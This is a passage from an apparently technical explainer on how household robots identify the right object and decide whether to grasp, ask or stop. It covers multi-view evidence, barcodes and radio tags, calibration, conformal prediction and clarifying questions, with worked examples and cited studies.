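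| Swap the instruction: hairspray on the left, disinfectant in the middle, "disinfectant" | Middle | Left | Right |
| Remove the target: disinfectant on the left, no hairspray, "hairspray" | No grasp | Left | Left |
| Remove the instruction: hairspray on the left, disinfectant in the middle, no request | No grasp | Left | Unpredictable |

The disinfectant has to be in the middle when the instruction changes. If it were on the right, as it was in training, a robot using the instruction shortcut would pass the test. A builder who doesn't know where objects were in training can try many positions and check whether the hand keeps returning to the same place.

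The builder should first check that the robot can fetch both cans under ordinary conditions, so that poor handling isn't mistaken for a misunderstood request. The builder should then record where the gripper first closes, as well as whether the robot completes the task, so that a wrong first grasp counts as an error even if the robot later completes the task.

Tests that remove the instruction should also include a trial with an unrelated sentence, because the robot's software may block an empty request before it reaches the VLA. If the robot still reaches for something when the target is missing, a separate detector that can report that an object is absent should check the shelf before the VLA starts moving the robot.

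## Collecting further evidence before grasping

A detector that scans the shelf before the arm moves can make the same mistake as the recogniser it is meant to check. After the HomeRobot experiment, Iranmanesh and Liu proposed three safeguards that gather more evidence without changing the encoder. They did not test any of the three, so the last two columns of the table below are predictions based on how the stickers worked.

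| Safeguard | Errors it should catch | Errors it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirm a label from several angles or distances before storing it | A misleading word or neighbouring object that affects only one view | A misleading word that is legible in every view |
| Flag crops that contain printed text and check them again before storing a label | A misleading sticker that a text detector can find | Confusion caused by colour, shape or background |
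| Run the recogniser again just before the grasp | A poor early view, or an object that somebody has since moved | An error that the recogniser repeats |

Confirming labels from several views would probably have prevented the three knife grasps, because the sticker behind the knife would have left the rectangular crop when the robot moved sideways. It would help less with a sticker in plain sight, and it could make the robot reject the correct can if only one side is visible.

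The text flag has a different problem, which is that the real hairspray's label would also trigger it. The flag's usefulness depends on how good the further check is, and Iranmanesh and Liu don't specify what that check should be.

A recheck just before the grasp may repeat the first error, and one made afterwards can undo a correct grasp. *Learning to Compose* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that had picked up the right book. Its software then searched the image for the book again and selected a similar one on the table. Because that book was low down, the software classified the lift as failed and opened the gripper. The researchers then tried to make the check recognise the book on the table as a known competitor. A check after the grasp therefore has to track the object in the hand, because a new search for the best match may select a different object.

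### Why three views may be worth only one

Suppose the robot thinks a can is equally likely to be the hairspray or something else. Each new view changes the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that result if the can is the hairspray, divided by the probability of getting it if the can is something else:

new odds = old odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the views are independent, meaning that once the can's identity is known, an error in one view doesn't make an error in another more likely.

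| Three views that all match "hairspray" | Odds | Probability of hairspray |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, each favouring hairspray 4 to 1 | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| All repeat whatever error affected the first | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| A sticker makes a match equally likely for either can | 1 to 1 | 50% |

In the last row, a hundred more views would still leave the probability at 50%. If software multiplied the ratios as if the views were independent and reliable, it would report 98.5% in all three cases.

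New views help when the angle caused the error. *Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIP on computer models of objects from 55 categories. CLIP's accuracy averaged 23.8% across all angles, but was 40.1 percentage points higher from the best angle for each category. For bottles, it was 25.2% on average and 73.6% from the best angle. A robot doesn't know the best angle in advance, so Fan and colleagues trained software to choose views and weigh the evidence from each. This raised accuracy from 29.6% to 53.3%.

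*Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (Velez, Hemann and colleagues, 2014) explains why nearby views often share errors. The lighting, the background and the object's surroundings affect all of them, so a stationary robot learns almost nothing new after a handful of images. The paper's planner learned how strongly views were correlated and spread its views out. In simulations with two signs to find, a planner that assumed views were independent became overconfident and was worse at telling real signs from false detections. With only one sign, the difference was well within the margin of error. The two planners also differed in other ways, so the experiment supports spreading out views less strongly than the reasoning does.

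The assumption of independence is still common. *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025), a survey of robot mapping, says that combining "multiple independent observations" averages out noise. *FUS3DMaps* (2026) treats the estimates from its two map layers as independent and free of systematic bias. *EvidMTL* (2025) instead gives less weight to repeated measurements from similar viewpoints. That should help with glare or an awkward angle, but it may not help with a large HAIRSPRAY sticker, which can be legible from viewpoints far apart.

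A more direct remedy is to check the recogniser's output against a source that makes different mistakes. Heckman, Biggie and colleagues built maps from driving data and indoor scans in *Belief Consistency Between Foundation-Model Evidence and Geometric Perception in Persistent Robotic Maps* (2026). Their software discarded a VLM's claim about an object if a second source contradicted it at that moment. The share of objects listed as cars in the map that really were cars rose from 43.9% to 99.7%.

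The second source in that test was the dataset's own correct labels, which the researchers also used to score the map. In a more realistic test with an ordinary segmentation model, the share was still 98.3%, but it was only 18.7% for pedestrians. The segmentation model can recognise only a fixed list of classes. To apply this method to the shelf, a builder would need a second recogniser that can tell hairspray from disinfectant and isn't affected by the same sticker.

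### A robot that can look again or defer

*Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (Koh, Dinesh and colleagues, September 2026) describes a robot arm that decides whether to grasp, look again, remove a cover or defer. Each request describes an object and, if necessary, specifies whether it is inside or outside a container.

The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B answers four separate questions about each candidate. Three are about whether its colour, shape and markings fit the request, and the possible answers are "supported", "contradicted" and "unobservable". The fourth is about whether the candidate is inside the container. The software repeats the questions with the answers assigned to different letters and averages the results, so that a bias toward one letter doesn't affect the choice.

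If the VLM finds that any attribute contradicts the request, the software treats the candidate as a mismatch. A match requires support for all three attributes. A can with HAIRSPRAY printed on it would therefore fail if the robot expected a different colour. But the answers aren't independent evidence, because one model produces them all from the same images.

The robot divides its belief among the objects it has found, the possibility that it hasn't yet seen the target, and the possibility that the target is absent. If it has found any objects at the start, they share 48% of the belief, "not yet seen" gets 33%, and "absent" gets 19%. When the robot finds new objects, it transfers 9/14 of the "not yet seen" belief to them. If it lifted a cover straight away and found one can, the can would receive about 21% before the VLM had answered any questions about it.

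The software then updates these beliefs using how often each combination of answers occurred in earlier runs. To allow for correlated views, it raises the likelihoods from an object's nth observation to the power 1/√n. Three views that each favour the hairspray 4 to 1 then give

4^(1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3) ≈ 24 to 1

or 96%, instead of 98.5%. This is a modest correction. If all three views repeated one error, the right figure would still be 80%, and the formula takes no account of how similar the views are. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee calibrated beliefs.

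The robot also can't use this method to establish that an object is absent after a failed search. A mismatch affects "not yet seen" and "absent" equally, so the balance between them doesn't change. So when the robot defers, it has decided not to grasp but hasn't established that the object is missing.

A planner chooses an action by considering up to three information-gathering steps ahead and comparing their penalties with those for grasping and deferring. A conformal rule, a type explained in the next section, also blocks the grasp while a second suitable candidate has a probability above about 6%. In one episode, the probability assigned to the intended object rose from 29% to 80% after a view from the right, and to over 99.9% after a closer, higher view.

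The planner's penalties need attention before anyone uses it with household chemicals. The penalty is 1 for grasping the wrong object and 0.8 for deferring when the target is present. If the robot is certain the target is present, grasping has a lower expected penalty than deferring once its belief in a candidate passes about 22%, including the small additional penalties for a grasp. Taking another look has a much smaller penalty than either, so the robot will usually look first, but when it has no views left it may grasp on weak evidence.

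### What the retrieval tests found

Koh and colleagues ran 25 simulated episodes, five in each of five situations. They compared their system with four earlier methods adapted to the same robot, of which IntroPlan performed best. They also tested versions of their own system with parts removed or simplified.

| Version | Visible | Partly hidden | Covered | Ambiguous | Absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
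| Full system | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 19 |
| IntroPlan | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| No memory across views | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| Separate beliefs about identity and container | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| Simpler prediction of future views | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 21 |
| No conformal rule | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 19 |
| No defer action | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| No conformal rule or defer action | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 17 |

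The full system succeeded in 19 of 25 episodes and IntroPlan in 12. Of the five methods, only the full system succeeded at least once in every situation. However, the 95% intervals overlap, at 56.6% to 88.5% for the full system and 30.0% to 66.5% for IntroPlan. Koh and colleagues also used the same episodes during development, which may have favoured their system.

The evidence for each individual part is weaker. Two simplified versions scored higher than the full system, and removing the conformal rule did not change any success count. Memory across views helped when the target was partly hidden, but the system did better without it when the target was covered or ambiguous. With five episodes per situation, any of these differences could be due to chance.

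Without the defer action, the robot failed all five episodes with an absent target, because deferring was the only way to succeed in them. Caution may also have reduced retrievals. In the last row, the robot had neither the conformal rule nor the defer action and retrieved 17 of the 20 targets that were present, compared with 14 for the full system. The success counts don't show how many failures were wrong-object grasps and how many were unnecessary deferrals, the breakdown a builder of household robots would most want.

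On a physical arm, the system succeeded in all five trials in each of four ordinary conditions. Average times ranged from 134 seconds for a visible target to 209 seconds for a covered one. The system also recovered in all five trials when the researchers made its software falsely report a failed grasp, but it deferred in all five when they made the software report a failed camera movement, even though the target was there. It may have deferred because it can't repeat an information-gathering action within an episode. It would be sensible to allow at least one retry. Builders may also want to reserve the full procedure for doubtful cases, since two minutes is a long wait for a visible object.

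### Finding one person's cup

Answering all four of those questions may still not identify "my cup" if the household owns several cups of the same colour and shape. Instance matching compares the candidates with photographs of the particular object. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) adds instance matching to VLAs without retraining them. Its system handles "bring my cup" as follows:

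1. The owner supplies about five photographs of the cup.
2. Grounding DINO finds every cup in the camera image.
3. DINOv2, the encoder trained without captions, turns the photographs and the crops of the cups into embeddings.
4. Each photograph votes for the crop with the highest cosine similarity, and the crop with the most votes wins. Average similarity breaks ties.
5. The software tints the winning cup red in the image and changes the instruction to "bring the red cup".
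6. A tracker keeps the tint on the same cup while the arm moves.

The VLA needed both the tint and the new wording. In one set of simulated tasks, it succeeded 83.5% of the time with both, 5.2% with the tint alone and 18.8% with the wording alone. A system therefore has to identify the right cup and also pass that result to the VLA in a form it can use.

Lee and colleagues tested a real arm with the owner's object placed among two others of the same kind. The unmodified VLA selected the right one in 30.0% of trials, about the same as guessing. Versions that used words instead of photographs reached 40% to 45%, and instance matching reached 80.0%. When the robot also had to put the object somewhere, instance matching raised success from 18.8% to 58.8%. In simulation, adding photographs brought diminishing gains, with success at 61.9% for one photograph, 78.4% for three, 83.5% for five and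 85.2% for seven. The photographs for the real arm came from the robot's own cameras, so phone pictures might work less well.

The method fails when a look-alike scores higher than the owner's object, and the tracker then keeps highlighting the wrong one. With several cameras, the software matches the photographs separately in each view, so it can also highlight different objects across views. This caused 50.9% of failures in the real trials. In the other 49.1%, the highlighting was right but the robot handled the object badly.

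Selecting the same cup in every camera view would help only if it were the right cup. VLMs may not be reliable enough to match objects between views. *Towards Cross-View Point Correspondence in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that they sometimes reused the first image's coordinates in the second, or identified the target correctly but pointed to the wrong pixel. If the builder knows where the cameras are, the software can instead calculate whether the highlighted regions occupy the same place in the room.

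A missing cup is a more serious problem, because the vote always picks one of the cups the detector finds. If the owner's cup is in the dishwasher, all five photographs may best match the same wrong cup, and their agreement will look like strong evidence. Every test included the owner's object, so the success rates don't cover this case. If the detector finds no cup at all, the software passes the unmarked image to the VLA, which may reach for something anyway. A household version should stop instead, and should also require a minimum similarity before accepting the winning cup.

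The robot could compare the objects on the shelf with photographs of the owner's hairspray, which wouldn't require matching an image to a word. It still couldn't tell two identical cans apart or detect that somebody had refilled one.

### Barcodes and radio tags

A barcode identifies a product, so it can distinguish hairspray from disinfectant but not one can of the same hairspray from another. The robot needs a database of barcodes, and it often has to turn the can until the code faces a camera. The method fails if the code is hidden, damaged or covered by another code, or if the container no longer holds its original contents.

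A barcode can correct a visual error only if the robot isn't already too confident in that error. Suppose three views of a disinfectant each wrongly favor hairspray by 4 to 1, giving combined odds of 64 to 1. The scanner then reads the disinfectant's barcode, a result 1,000 times more likely if the object is the disinfectant than if it is hairspray. The odds of hairspray fall to 64 to 1,000, a probability of about 6%. But if the robot had counted ten similar views as independent, the odds before the scan would have been 4¹⁰, or about a million to 1, and the robot would still assign hairspray a probability of 99.9% after the scan.

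*An Approach For Robots To Deal With Objects* (2012) used QR codes as visual markers to help robots handle objects. *AirCode* (2017) built several optical codes into each object during manufacture, so that a robot could identify the object and calculate its position from any side. Both methods require specially prepared objects, so they don't show how reliably a home robot could read ordinary barcodes on curved, partly hidden packaging.

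A robot can read a radio tag without seeing it, and the tag can identify an individual object, which helps when two people own the same product. In RoboticsTomorrow's *New RFID technology helps robots find household objects* (2014), one of the developers said such tags could identify billions of objects with "essentially zero false positives" and gave the example of delivering a medicine bottle to the right person.

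That claim concerns the tag's number, and the robot still has to work out which object the tag is on. In *Finding and Navigating to Household Objects with UHF RFID Tags*, Deyle, Reynolds and Kemp note that signal strength varies with an object's pose, material and surroundings. So a strong signal may show that the hairspray is on the shelf without showing which of two neighbouring cans it is. A short-range reader could help identify the right can. In the 2012 work, the dishes had tags and the table had a reader, so a reading links a dish to that table.

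Electronics Online's *New RFID technology helps robots find objects* reports that the PR2 robot used by Deyle and colleagues travelled through a home and used radio tags to locate a medicine bottle, television remote, phone and hairbrush. Finding those objects is easier than choosing between two tagged cans that are touching. A tag also identifies only the object it was registered to, so if it falls off and somebody sticks it on the disinfectant, the robot will identify the wrong can with high confidence. As *A New Vision for Smart Objects and the Internet of Things* (2015) explains, an ordinary tag provides only identity, so it can't detect a change of contents.

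### Weight, touch and storage places

Weight is useful mainly for ruling objects out. Suppose the hairspray can weighs 80 g empty and 330 g full, while the disinfectant can weighs 100 g empty and 500 g full. A reading of 420 g rules out the hairspray, but a reading of 250 g fits either can. If 250 g is equally likely for both, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reading doesn't help distinguish them. The robot has to lift a can to weigh it, so weighing can't prevent the robot from grasping the wrong object, but it can prevent the robot from handing that object over.

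Touch can reveal an object's stiffness, texture and shape. It could easily distinguish the towel from a can, even in the dark or if either had a misleading sticker. However, two metal cans may feel the same apart from their caps, and a clumsy touch could knock one over. A printed word doesn't change an object's weight or how it feels, so weight and touch are both attractive second sources. Koh et al. and Lee et al. relied on cameras to identify objects, so their results don't show how much weight or touch would help. A builder would have to measure that with the household's own containers, both full and nearly empty.

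An object's usual storage place gives the robot evidence before it sees anything. If the hairspray is on the left of the shelf nine times out of ten, the robot can start with odds of 9 to 1 for the can on the left. But this evidence depends on people putting things back, and using it can reproduce the VLA error of reaching for an object's old position. The *OASIS* robot also succeeded less often in the trials where objects had new places.

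An overconfident estimate of an object's location can be worse than no estimate. *Language as a Sensor* (2026) combined camera observations with location estimates based on verbal descriptions. In episodes where the camera saw the target, vision alone had a final score of −0.60 (higher is better). Adding overconfident estimates from three language-based methods lowered the score to between −1.85 and −6.22. A storage place should therefore guide where the robot looks first but have only a limited influence on its choice of can.

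The best next check depends on what might have gone wrong.

| Possible fault | Evidence that could reveal it | Evidence likely to miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glare or an awkward angle hides the can's shape | A view from another side | Another image from the same place |
| The disinfectant has a HAIRSPRAY sticker on it | Barcode, radio tag, photographs of the owner's can | More views of the sticker |
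| Two people own identical cans | Radio tag, or a mark added by the owner | Barcode, weight |
| Somebody has moved a radio tag to another can | Barcode, photographs | The radio tag |
| Somebody has refilled the hairspray can with water | The owner's handwritten note, sometimes weight | Barcode, radio tag, photographs |

When the robot can't tell which fault is likely, getting another view is usually the easiest first check. If the answer stays the same, the next check should use a different kind of evidence, even if the robot has to pick up the can and turn it before handing it over.

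## Deciding whether to grasp, ask or stop

After these checks, the robot has only a probability for each candidate. It has to decide whether to grasp one, ask the person or leave everything where it is. Asking about every object would be tiresome, so the robot needs a way to tell when a probability is high enough to act on.

### Calibration

A calibrated robot's reported confidence matches how often it is right. To measure how far a robot falls short of this, a builder sorts its past choices into groups by reported confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of right choices. The expected calibration error averages these gaps, weighted by group size:

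ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of choices in group m, and N is the total. Suppose the robot reported 90% confidence in each of 100 choices and got 70 right, and reported 60% in each of another 100 and got 60 right. The error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. This average understates the problem, because the robot is overconfident only in the cases where it would grasp without asking.

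The builder can correct the robot's confidence scores afterwards. Isotonic regression, for example, fits a curve from reported confidence to observed accuracy that never slopes downwards. If the robot is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the corrected score is 70%. The correction can't reverse the order of two candidates, so it doesn't make the robot better at choosing between them.

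To decide when to ask, a robot also needs confidence scores that are lower for wrong choices than for right ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A robot that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every object is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help it decide which objects to ask about.

### Working out which candidates to keep

Conformal prediction turns probabilities into a set of plausible candidates, and it works even if the probabilities aren't calibrated. For example, a builder might accept that the set will miss the right object 10% of the time, and have 99 calibration scenes in which the right object is known.

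1. For each scene, compute an error score: 1 minus the probability that the robot gave the right object.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where n is the number of scenes, ε is the error allowance and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.72.
4. In a new scene, keep every candidate with an error score of at most 0.72, which means a probability of at least 0.28.

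| Candidate | Probability | Error score if it is the target | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hairspray | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Disinfectant | 0.34 | 0.66 | Yes |
| Towel | 0.11 | 0.89 | No |

Two candidates remain, so the robot asks. (This 0.28 is a probability and has nothing to do with the similarity threshold of 0.28 in the HomeRobot experiment.)

The method works because the error score of a new scene from the same source as the calibration scenes is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among their scores. The new score therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest score, and whenever that happens, the right object is in the set. This holds even when the probabilities are poor, but poor probabilities make the sets larger, so the robot asks more often.

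A 1% allowance needs at least 99 scenes. With 99, the cut-off is the score at position 100 × 0.99 = 99, which is the largest. With 98, the position is 99 × 0.99 = 98.01, which rounds up to 99, but there are only 98 scores, so the robot would have to keep every candidate. In general, the number of scenes n must be at least 1/ε − 1, so a 0.1% allowance needs 999. With only the minimum number, the worst scene alone sets the cut-off. If its score is 0.97, the robot keeps every candidate with a probability of at least 0.03, including the towel.

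The 90% is also an average over all the calibration collections the builder might have gathered. With 99 scenes, about one collection in twenty would give a true rate below roughly 85%. A careful builder therefore collects more scenes or sets a target above the rate they want to promise.

### From KnowNo to acting, asking or learning

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Its system, KnowNo, has a language model propose four next steps, labelled A to D, and adds E for "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each letter. Scoring one letter avoids a bias in scoring whole sentences, whose probability depends heavily on their length. If somebody says "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter holds a metal bowl and a plastic one, both options may stay in the set,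 in which case the robot asks which bowl the person means.

Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration scenes and allowed for the possibility that these were unrepresentative by chance. By their formula, to promise 85% with 99% confidence, they must aim for about 89%. For tasks with several steps, they score the whole sequence by its least certain correct step, because the steps depend on one another and can't count as separate scenes. Their method, KnowNo, needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

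It still asked many unnecessary questions when Liang, Zhang and Fisac later tested it in *Introspective Planning* (2024). Their own system, IntroPlan, adds a collection of worked examples. To build the collection, they gave a language model the correct options for each past task and had it explain why they were correct. When a new request arrives, the software finds the three most similar tasks and gives the model their explanations before it answers. The model can then either list the valid options directly or supply probabilities for conformal prediction. IntroPlan later came second in Koh and colleagues' retrieval tests.

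The table gives results for 200 household tasks with GPT-4 Turbo and a target of 85%. The last column also counts cases where the robot chose one option even though the request was ambiguous.

| Method | Right option in the set | Asked | Asked when the request was clear | Wrong or overconfident when it didn't ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| IntroPlan, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
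| IntroPlan, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo came within half a point of its target, but it asked questions about half of the clear requests and was often wrong when it didn't ask. The direct version of IntroPlan did best on every error measure but has no guarantee. Part of its lead in the second column comes from the 85% target, which a builder could raise, though this would lead to more questions. Still, having a guarantee does not mean that a method is the most accurate one available.

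A question can also offer the wrong choices. If somebody asks for a soda and the robot offers Coke, Sprite and an apple, it hasn't understood the request. KnowNo's sets of options included at least one that didn't fit the instruction in 51.0% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the conformal version of IntroPlan and 5.5% for its direct version.

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whatever step the person picks. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops that assumption. Its robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each with a learned simulator and has a VLM describe the results in words. The VLM then judges which description fits the request, with "none of the above" as an option. If only "none" remains in the set, the robot asks a person to correct the arm by remote control and learns from the correction.

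VLMs tend to favour one reading of an ambiguous request. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the VLM first list what the person might mean, with a probability for each meaning θ, and then score every option y under each meaning:

P(y) = Σ_θ P(y | θ) × P(θ | request)

The method also requires the set to contain every acceptable option, so that the robot doesn't guess when the person hasn't chosen between two. It was calibrated on 80 pairs of scenes and instructions, with a target of 85%. With 80 pairs, the smallest error rate it could allow would be 1/81, or about 1.2%. When a real arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, asking raised success on ambiguous requests by 15 percentage points over the same system without calibration, which is three more successes in 20 trials.

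For the shelf, their scheme suggests the following responses.

| Candidates left in the set | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Hairspray | Grasp it |
| Hairspray and disinfectant | Ask a question that separates them |
| Hairspray and "none of these" | Show the can and ask |
| "None of these" | Search elsewhere or report that the hairspray is missing |
| Nothing | Don't grasp; look again or ask an open question |

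The last row, an empty set, can occur when no candidate is convincing. With a cut-off of 0.28, for example, four objects scoring 0.25 each would all be excluded. An empty set therefore means great uncertainty, but software that asks only when it finds two or more candidates would not ask in this case.

### Judging a VLM by its past record

KnowNo and its successors take their probabilities from the same model that makes the choice, so the probabilities share its biases. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that this problem remains even if you check whether a VLM gives the same answer for several altered copies of the image. If a VLM has learned to go by the word HAIRSPRAY, it may choose the mislabelled disinfectant, report high confidence and choose it again when the image is slightly blurred.

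Their alternative estimates how often the VLM was right in similar cases with known answers.

1. The detector OWL-ViT proposes regions, and the software records whether the VLM accepts or rejects each one.
2. The software compares the new case with past cases in three ways: Sentence-BERT compares the wording of the requests, CLIP compares across images and text, and DINOv2 compares the images.
3. Each past case gets a weight that shrinks with its three distances.
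4. From the weighted cases, the software estimates how often such a region is the target and how often the VLM accepts targets and other objects.
5. Isotonic regression then corrects the resulting probability.

The weight of a past case is

w = exp(−10 × (d_text + d_cross + d_visual))

A case at a distance of 0.05 on all three measures has a weight of about 0.22. Raising the visual distance to 0.5 lowers the weight to about 0.002, so a case hardly counts unless it is close on all three measures.

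Suppose the similar cases are 40 regions, 10 of which were targets. The VLM accepted 9 of the targets and 6 of the other 30 regions. A region that the VLM accepts is therefore the target with probability 9 / (9 + 6) = 60%, before a small correction for scarce data and regardless of the VLM's confidence.

The method also distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. If there are few similar calibration cases, the software reports epistemic uncertainty, meaning it lacks evidence about such requests. If there are many and the VLM was often wrong in them, it reports aleatoric uncertainty, which here indicates a known weakness. Adding calibration cases would help only with epistemic uncertainty.

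The estimate isn't fully independent of the errors it should detect, because the search for similar cases uses CLIP. A HAIRSPRAY sticker on the disinfectant could lead CLIP to favour past cases with real hairspray, in which the VLM was right, and the estimate would then be too high. The DINOv2 comparison limits this effect, but spray cans look similar. Zhang and colleagues tested noise, hidden areas, typos and rephrased requests, but not misleading labels.

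The next table shows results on one of the test sets of RoboRefIt, the robot-grasping dataset. Ranking quality is the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when correct regions score above incorrect ones.

| Model | Right region, before and after | Ranking quality, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Molmo, pointing | 66.9% → 69.1% | 44.4 → 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, drawing boxes | 76.4% → 77.7% | 60.3 → 77.1 |
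| Qwen2.5-VL, scoring marked regions | 46.3% → 50.8% | 23.9 → 47.3 |

The robot would choose only slightly better, but it would be much better at telling which of its choices to doubt, which it needs to decide when to ask. Some of the gain was easy to get because a VLM that only points or draws a box gives no graded score to begin with.

The shared-error argument is right in principle, but a VLM changing its answer is still useful evidence. On one RefCOCO test set, Qwen2.5-VL's ranking quality rose from 80.0 to 86.0 with past cases, to 87.9 when the researchers instead ran the VLM on three altered copies of the image, and to 91.6 with both. Stated confidence did much worse. In simulated conversations on RoboRefIt, using it to decide what to ask about was barely better than asking about objects at random. KnowNo also did poorly there, but the version tested used stated confidence instead of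 the letter probabilities it was designed for.

### The Fetch robot trials

Zhang and colleagues then tested their system on a Fetch robot with a table of household objects. They arranged ten scenes of seven objects each, half scattered and half stacked, for 70 trials per method. The instructions were deliberately broad, such as "pick all medical objects". The robot could ask a question, confirm an object, grasp it or move an obstacle.

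One comparison method, GPT-5.1, made every decision from the instruction and a description of the scene. Another, "grounded GPT-5.1", also made the decisions, but the researchers' software found and identified the objects for it. Neither had the uncertainty estimates. The success rates below are calculated from the failure counts, assuming each failure made one trial unsuccessful.

| Method | Wrong object chosen | Other failures | Implied success |
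| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty with planning, questions by Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 2 | 86% |
| Uncertainty with a simple threshold, questions by Qwen2.5-VL | 9 | 2 | 84% |
| Uncertainty with a simple threshold, questions by GPT-5.1 | 2 | 0 | 97% |
| Grounded GPT-5.1 | 28 | 3 | 56% |
| GPT-5.1 | 26 | 3 | 59% |

Better perception software didn't help GPT-5.1, so it probably failed mainly because it committed to an interpretation too early. The 70 trials share ten scenes, so they aren't fully independent, but that can't explain such a large gap between the groups. GPT-5.1 is now several generations old, and a newer model might ask for clarification more readily.

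The two threshold versions differed only in which model wrote the questions. The version with better questions led to 2 wrong choices, compared with 9 for the other, though with so few trials this could be chance. But planning ahead made almost no difference, so a builder with limited time might do better to improve the questions than to add planning.

The planner's point values would need changing for household chemicals. It gains 5 points for grasping a target, loses 5 for grabbing another object and pays 2 for a question. Take a single candidate with probability p, and a person who always answers correctly:

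grasp now: 5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5

ask first, and grasp only after a yes: 5p − 2

The robot would ask if the probability that the can is the intended object is between 40% and 60%. Below 40%, even asking isn't worthwhile, so it would stop. At 61%, it would grasp the can without asking. If the penalty for grasping the wrong object were 50, it would ask up to 96%.

These trials support the uncertainty estimates but not the conformal guarantee, because the robot used thresholds and planning instead of conformal sets. Its past cases also came from public photographs rather than the laboratory.

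### What the guarantee leaves out

The argument about ranks holds only if new scenes come from the same source as the calibration scenes. A new home has different lighting, products and habits, and nothing in the method detects the change. The source of past cases also affected the Fetch robot's estimator. On RoboRefIt, cases from the same collection raised Molmo's ranking quality from 44.4 to 66.6, while cases from RefCOCO's everyday photographs raised it only to 53.2. Changing the encoder or the prompt can also make the old calibration invalid, so Yuan and colleagues recalibrate every time they retrain their robot.

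When someone deliberately mislabels a can, the scene is no longer a random draw. If a sticker changes the probabilities to 0.95 for the disinfectant, 0.04 for the hairspray and 0.01 for the towel, only the disinfectant passes the 0.28 cut-off, and the robot grasps it without asking. Adding scenes with stickers to the calibration set would help only if stickers in real homes were similar to those in the set and no more common.

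A missing target causes the same silent error. When the hairspray was in the bathroom, the disinfectant's softmax score was 99.9%, which again left only one candidate in the set. The calibration scenes therefore have to include some where the target is absent and "none of these" is the correct answer, and that option needs its own score.

The right cut-off for a confidence score also depends on the number of objects. *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Uncertainty Alignment for Robotic Scene Understanding* (Xu, Kamat and Menassa, 2025) describes this problem for a robot choosing rooms from requests such as "a place to rest". In a small home, two matching rooms might score 0.4 each. In a building with ten rooms, the matching rooms might score only 0.095 each, because the total is split among more rooms. A cut-off of 0.28 would keep both rooms in the small home and none in the large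 building. Xu and colleagues therefore let the number of rooms kept adapt to the number of rooms in the building. The same problem arises when a robot has to choose from a crowded kitchen cupboard and then from a bathroom shelf with three objects.

The average error rate can be acceptable even when the rate for rare objects is very high. Suppose a household makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them for chemicals. If the set of candidate objects omits the right one in 82 of the 980 ordinary requests and 18 of the 20 chemical requests, the overall error rate is 10%, but the rate for chemicals is 90%. Calibrating chemicals separately, with a stricter error limit that reflects the potential harm, addresses this problem, but a 1% limit requires at least 99 calibration scenes in which the requested object is a chemical.

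The allowance doesn't limit the error rate among grasps made without asking, either. Suppose the robot asks a question for 40 of 100 requests and grasps directly for the other 60. If all ten permitted misses fall among those 60, one direct grasp in six is wrong. KnowNo's 35.3% in the earlier table shows that this problem occurs in practice.

*SafeGround* (2026) addresses that problem more directly, with a rule for software that clicks on items on a screen. The software samples a model's answer several times and measures how widely the answers scatter. It uses held-out calibration cases to find how much scatter it can allow without exceeding the user's maximum error rate. If the scatter is below that limit, the software acts on the answer. Otherwise, it declines or passes the case on. A robot could use the same rule to decide when to grasp directly, although it would again need calibration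 cases that resemble the home.

### Questions that separate the candidates

Once the robot decides to ask, the wording of its question determines how much it learns. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Visual Grounding for Human-Aided Ambiguity Resolution*, Tziafas and Kasaei (2022) had people distinguish similar objects by colour or position, as in "the red mug" or "the mug next to the flashlight". In *MIGU*, Lu, Xiao and Hsu (2026) had the robot calculate which question to ask. It uses a VLM to check attributes such as colour, size and position for every candidate, and considers each attribute that only some candidates have. After a yes or no, it will pick the most probable candidate that fits the answer, so its chance of being right with a given question is the highest probability in the "yes" group plus the highest in the "no" group.

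Suppose the hairspray stands on the left, and the probabilities are again 0.55, 0.34 and 0.11.

| Question | "Yes" group | "No" group | Chance of being right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No question | – | – | 55% |
| "Is it a can?" | Hairspray, disinfectant | Towel | 0.55 + 0.11 = 66% |
| "Is it the one on the left?" | Hairspray | Disinfectant, towel | 0.55 + 0.34 = 89% |

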